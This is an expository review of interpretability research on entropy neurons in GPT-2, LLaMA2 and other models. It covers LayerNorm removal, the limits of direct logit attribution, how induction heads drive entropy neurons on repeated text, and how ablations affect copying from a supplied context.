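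The forum post also reports that the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL had a combined effect about ten times weaker than those in GPT-2 Small, and that they raised confidence rather than lowering it. The paper's appendix describes the effect of ablation in GPT-2 XL the other way round, apparently by mistake. The neurons could raise confidence by cancelling something already in the null space, but the team did not test this.

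### Overconfidence without LayerNorm

The models without LayerNorm were also more confident. In GPT-2 Medium, mean entropy fell from 2.86 in the original model to 2.53 in the version without LayerNorm, and the expected calibration error rose to 0.034. The paper lists the original error as 0.0019, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. Because 0.0019 is far outside that interval, it is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019. If so, the error slightly less than doubled, rather than increasing eighteenfold as the printed figure implies.

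The disabled entropy neurons probably account for only part of the overconfidence. Removing LayerNorm lowered entropy by about 12%, while ablating the top three entropy neurons in the original model lowered it by little more than 3%. Other entropy neurons may explain some of the difference, and so may the fine-tuning itself. In GPT-2 XL, the control had a mean entropy of 2.358, lower than both the original's 2.396 and the 2.381 of the model without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was still the worst calibrated, with an error of 0.025 against 0.022 for the other two.

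Baroni's team agrees that other factors must contribute. They suggest that without LayerNorm, the attention and MLP blocks receive more variable inputs, which may make them worse at handling uncertainty. They also point to GPT-2 Small, where ablating the top three neurons in the control made its entropy match that of the model without LayerNorm, at about 2.785, but left a difference of 0.06 in loss. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because we would expect equal entropies if the disabled neurons did explain the extra confidence, and the gap in loss could come from other damage done by removing LayerNorm. The question is still open, and Baroni, Khara and colleagues listed the cause of the overconfidence as a topic for future work in *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, their slides for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference.

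### What direct logit attribution misses

Direct logit attribution is a standard method for estimating how much one component of a model contributed to a prediction. It divides the component's output by the LayerNorm scale recorded in the original run, then multiplies by the unembedding matrix. Because the scale stays fixed, the method measures how the component's output moves the logits directly but misses how it rescales the other components' outputs. That rescaling accounts for most of an entropy neuron's effect, so direct logit attribution makes the neuron look almost irrelevant.

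The error can be large for other components too. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared the head's attributed contribution to the correct token's logit with the actual change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the scale. They call this actual change the direct effect, but it includes the rescaling that Stolfo and colleagues' direct effect leaves out. The average error was 49% of the average size of the actual change (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the two calculations are identical.

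The 49% figure may overstate the problem for other kinds of ablation. Subtracting a head's whole output sets it to zero, which can change the length of the residual stream more than replacing the output with its average. Rushing and Nanda compared three ablations of one head in Pythia 160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm scale fell on all of these tokens when they set the output to zero, on 98.75% when they used the average, and on about 91% when they substituted the head's output from unrelated text.

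A smaller LayerNorm scale enlarges the remaining logits, which can hide some of the damage from an ablation. Rushing and Nanda studied this as a form of self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates for a missing component. They found that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair, though they had expected nearly all of it to come from later attention heads and MLP blocks.

The ablations of entropy neurons suggest that the original GPT-2 Small may rely on LayerNorm, so freezing the scale could hide important behaviour. Heimersheim had argued that it probably does not, since GPT-2 Small performs almost as well after LayerNorm is removed, but that result shows only that a model can learn to do without LayerNorm.

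Freezing the scale is still reasonable for finding out which tokens a component favours. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) freezes it so that LayerNorm's compensation does not make a component look less important than it is. But to detect an entropy neuron, researchers have to let the scale change and measure the entropy as well as the logits.

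## What the neurons do on real and repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues ablated neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, to see when it helps or harms the model's predictions. They recorded whether the ablation raised or lowered the loss on individual tokens of C4 text. They used a clipped mean ablation, which resets the activation to its average only where it exceeds that average, to isolate the effect of strong activations.

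### A small cost and an occasional large saving

Clipping the neuron slightly lowered the loss on tokens that GPT-2 Small predicted correctly, but could raise it sharply where the model had confidently predicted the wrong token. Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging, meaning that the neuron spreads out the probability, which limits the loss from a confident mistake.

Their example is a passage about skin treatments containing the words "Skin Peeling and Mes". After "Mes", the model confidently predicts "otherapy", which would complete "Mesotherapy". But the writer had misspelled the word as "Mesotheraphy", which GPT-2 splits into different tokens, so the next token was "other". Neuron 11.2378 fires at "Mes" and reduces the loss. The model's prediction was sensible, and nothing in the preceding text indicated the typo. Lowering confidence is useful in such cases because web text contains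 enough typos to make near-certainty risky.

Clipping neuron 31.3228, the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, also lowered entropy, raised the loss on wrong predictions and lowered it on correct ones.

This pattern is weaker evidence of a targeted hedge than it looks, because any rise in temperature produces it. If L is the loss on a token, H the entropy of the prediction and T the temperature, then at T = 1

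dL/dT = H − L

Softening a prediction slightly therefore raises the loss if it was below the entropy H and lowers the loss if it was above H. The increase is at most H per unit of temperature, which is small when the model is confident, but the decrease has no such limit. For a prediction with an entropy of 0.1, a 10% rise in temperature adds about 0.009 to a loss of 0.01 and subtracts about 0.79 from a loss of 8.

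A neuron can do better than a fixed temperature only if it fires more in contexts where the model tends to be overconfident. One well-chosen example can't show this, and Stolfo and colleagues did not compare neuron 11.2378 with a fixed rise in temperature that adds the same average entropy. Their study of repeated text comes closer to showing this because it tests whether the neurons respond to a particular kind of context.

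### Repeating a passage

Induction heads are attention heads that let a model continue repeated text by copying it. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, then when A appears again, an induction head attends to B and raises its probability as the next token.

Stolfo and colleagues built 200-token sequences by taking 100 tokens from C4 and repeating them once. They give the number of sequences as 100 in the main text and 500 in the appendix. GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both fell significantly on the repeated half, and the average activations of four of its six entropy neurons (11.584, 11.2123, 11.2378 and 11.2910) changed substantially. In both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, entropy neurons had some of the largest changes of any last-layer neurons. Because their activations change this much, they clearly don't act as a constant bias, as Katz and Belinkov had guessed they did.

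The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation on the second pass to its average from the first. Clipping neuron 11.2378 cut entropy by up to 70%. Entropy was already low on the second pass, so the absolute drop was less dramatic than the percentage, but this one neuron was still making the model much less confident. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised entropy, so those two neurons make the model more confident during repetition, perhaps through cancellation in the null space.

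The experiment shows that neuron 11.2378 responds to repetition and limits the model's confidence, but it can't show that this improves calibration. In an exact duplicate, every token on the second pass matches the first, so lowering confidence there does almost nothing but make predictions worse. It can help only where repeats sometimes break off, as they do in ordinary writing, and the test sequences contain no such breaks.

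Token frequency neurons behaved differently in the same test on Pythia 410M. Clipping three of them raised entropy, so they had been making the model more confident. One of the three, neuron 23.417, lowers confidence on ordinary text, so its effect evidently depends on the context.

### Shorter repeats in ordinary text

To check the result on natural text, Stolfo and colleagues found 1,000 passages in C4 in which a string of six different tokens occurs twice. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping its activation to its average on random text lowered entropy by at most 20%.

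The smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean the neuron matters less in natural text, because most of the entropy neurons become more active as a repeat goes on, and a six-token repeat ends early. A fairer comparison would be with the first six tokens of the 100-token repeats.

Neuron 11.2870 has the opposite timing. It fires strongly on the first few tokens of a repeat and then fades, and it raises entropy in both synthetic and natural text. Stolfo and colleagues explain this with the example of a text that mentions "Mr. Smith" and later contains another "Mr." The model should not assign too high a probability to "Smith", because the writer may be introducing somebody else. After several matching tokens, copying is safer. A fixed temperature could not reduce confidence only at the start of a repeat, so the behavior of 11.2870 is better evidence of targeted hedging than the loss pattern of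 11.2378. The evidence still lacks a measurement of whether the model would be overconfident at the start of a repeat without 11.2870.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025) found in *Repetitions are not all alike* that repetition can also arise in more than one way. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and had them continue by always choosing the most likely token. The output fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They then built a second set of prompts that presented each looped phrase twice, so that the models produced the same loop by copying.

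In Pythia 1.4B, the two kinds of prompt produced identical text but different confidence. In spontaneous loops, entropy was low from the start. In copied loops, it began much higher and dropped quickly after the second repetition. Two attention heads contributed to both kinds of loop, while others contributed to only one. Some heads also worked against the repeated token in copied loops, more strongly with each cycle, so a model can also restrain copying without flattening the whole distribution. Mahaut and Franzon did not examine entropy neurons, but their results are a reason not to assume that neuron 11.2378 acts the same way in spontaneous loops as in copied ones.

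### From induction heads to entropy neurons

Wu's part of the project also covered what makes the entropy neurons respond to repetition. Induction heads were the obvious candidates. Stolfo and colleagues switched off the three strongest ones in GPT-2 Small: L5H1 (head 1 in layer 5), L5H5 and L6H9. They did this by forcing each head to attend only to the first token of the text, where inactive attention heads often attend.

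Switching off L5H1 alone cut the average activation of neuron 11.2378 on the second pass from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of the other two heads alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its level on the first pass. As controls, the researchers chose heads in the same two layers that also attended mostly to the first token but did not perform induction. Switching those off had little effect.

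The entropy neuron might be responding to information in the induction head's output about which token to copy. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced L5H1's output with its average over the second pass, which removes the information about particular tokens but keeps what the output has in common across repeated text. The activation of neuron 11.2378 fell only from about 9 to about 8. The average output therefore preserved roughly four fifths of the activation that turning the head off had removed, which suggests that the head produces a general signal that repetition is happening.

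That signal is not enough by itself, since adding the same average output on the first pass, where nothing repeats, hardly raised the neurons' activations. Stolfo and colleagues speculate that later components combine the signal with information from other heads, which detect that the current token has occurred before, and that the entropy neurons respond only when both are present.

They also estimated how much each earlier component contributed directly to each neuron's activation by multiplying the component's output by the neuron's input weights. They compared these estimates between repeated sequences and sequences whose first half they had replaced with unrelated text. The induction heads had a strong direct effect on neuron 11.2870. Head L5H1 raises the neuron's activation on the first few tokens of a repeat and lowers it afterwards, which may be why that activation fades. Earlier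 research had found that L5H1 specializes in long matches.

For the other five neurons, the strongest direct contributions came from later components, notably the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 10 and head L11H8. The induction heads' direct contribution often lowered a neuron's activation, even though switching the heads off also lowered it. Something between the heads and the neurons must therefore turn a negative contribution into a positive one, but nobody has worked out the full circuit.

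### Answers based on a supplied passage

The link also seems to hold when a model uses a passage without repeating it word for word. Kuleshova and colleagues tested this on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about supplied texts, using correct answers during which the induction heads were very active. Ablating the top five induction heads raised entropy and loss more than ablating random heads did, although it also made the entropy neurons less active. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

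Induction heads raise the model's confidence by supporting the copied answer and lower it by activating entropy neurons. Removing the heads raised entropy overall, so the first effect is larger.

Kuleshova's team argues that the second effect causes false alarms in systems that use high entropy to detect hallucinations, because a correct answer copied from the passage can still look uncertain. Their remedy, INTRYGUE, multiplies entropy by a score that is low when induction heads are active. On web-search questions answered by Llama 2 7B, it separated hallucinated from sound answers with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for maximum entropy alone (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This improvement doesn't show that entropy neurons cause the false alarms, because the induction score alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 in four settings.

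### When the passage contradicts what the model knows

If entropy neurons restrain copying, removing them might make a model more likely to repeat a false statement. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its last word, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". "Italy" would follow the context, "France" would match the model's memory, and any other answer would match neither. The team always took each model's most likely next token as its answer.

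The researchers mean-ablated all the selected entropy neurons in each model at once and repeated the test with 100 random sets of neurons. The table shows how many answers changed, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | Neither → context | Memory → context | All answers that changed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) | 0.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) | 0.1% |
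| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) | 0.5% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. In four of the five models, ablating these neurons moved answers towards the context, but most of those answers had matched neither the context nor the model's memory. The evidence that the neurons protect the model's memory from a false context is much weaker. More remembered answers switched to the context than after random ablations in only two models, Phi-1.5 and Mistral, and 3.1% of the answers that had matched neither source switched to the remembered fact in Llama-3-8B. Ablation changed the category of at most 1% of all answers, although in every model this was more than after at least 91% of the random ablations.

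These changes also probably do not come from the mechanism that defines entropy neurons. Rescaling alone can change the most likely token only through LayerNorm's bias, and Llama-3-8B and Mistral use RMSNorm, which has no bias term. The switches in those models must therefore come from the neurons' direct effects on the logits. To test whether rescaling restrains copying, researchers would need to measure how the probability of the context's answer changes, not only which answer is most likely.

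The results also depend heavily on the value that replaces each activation. When Tighidet and colleagues used a value up to three standard deviations above the average, 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers changed category, compared with 0.5% when they used the average itself. In GPT-2, using each neuron's most common activation changed 93.8% of answers. Such large changes probably reflect how far the replacement pushed the model from its normal state more than what the neurons usually do.

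The average is the more reasonable choice, but Tighidet and colleagues computed it over the same set of prompts, all of which contain a repeat. If entropy neurons fire strongly whenever text repeats, their average on these prompts is already high, and mean ablation leaves most of that activity in place. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem by clipping to the average from the first pass, before the repetition began.
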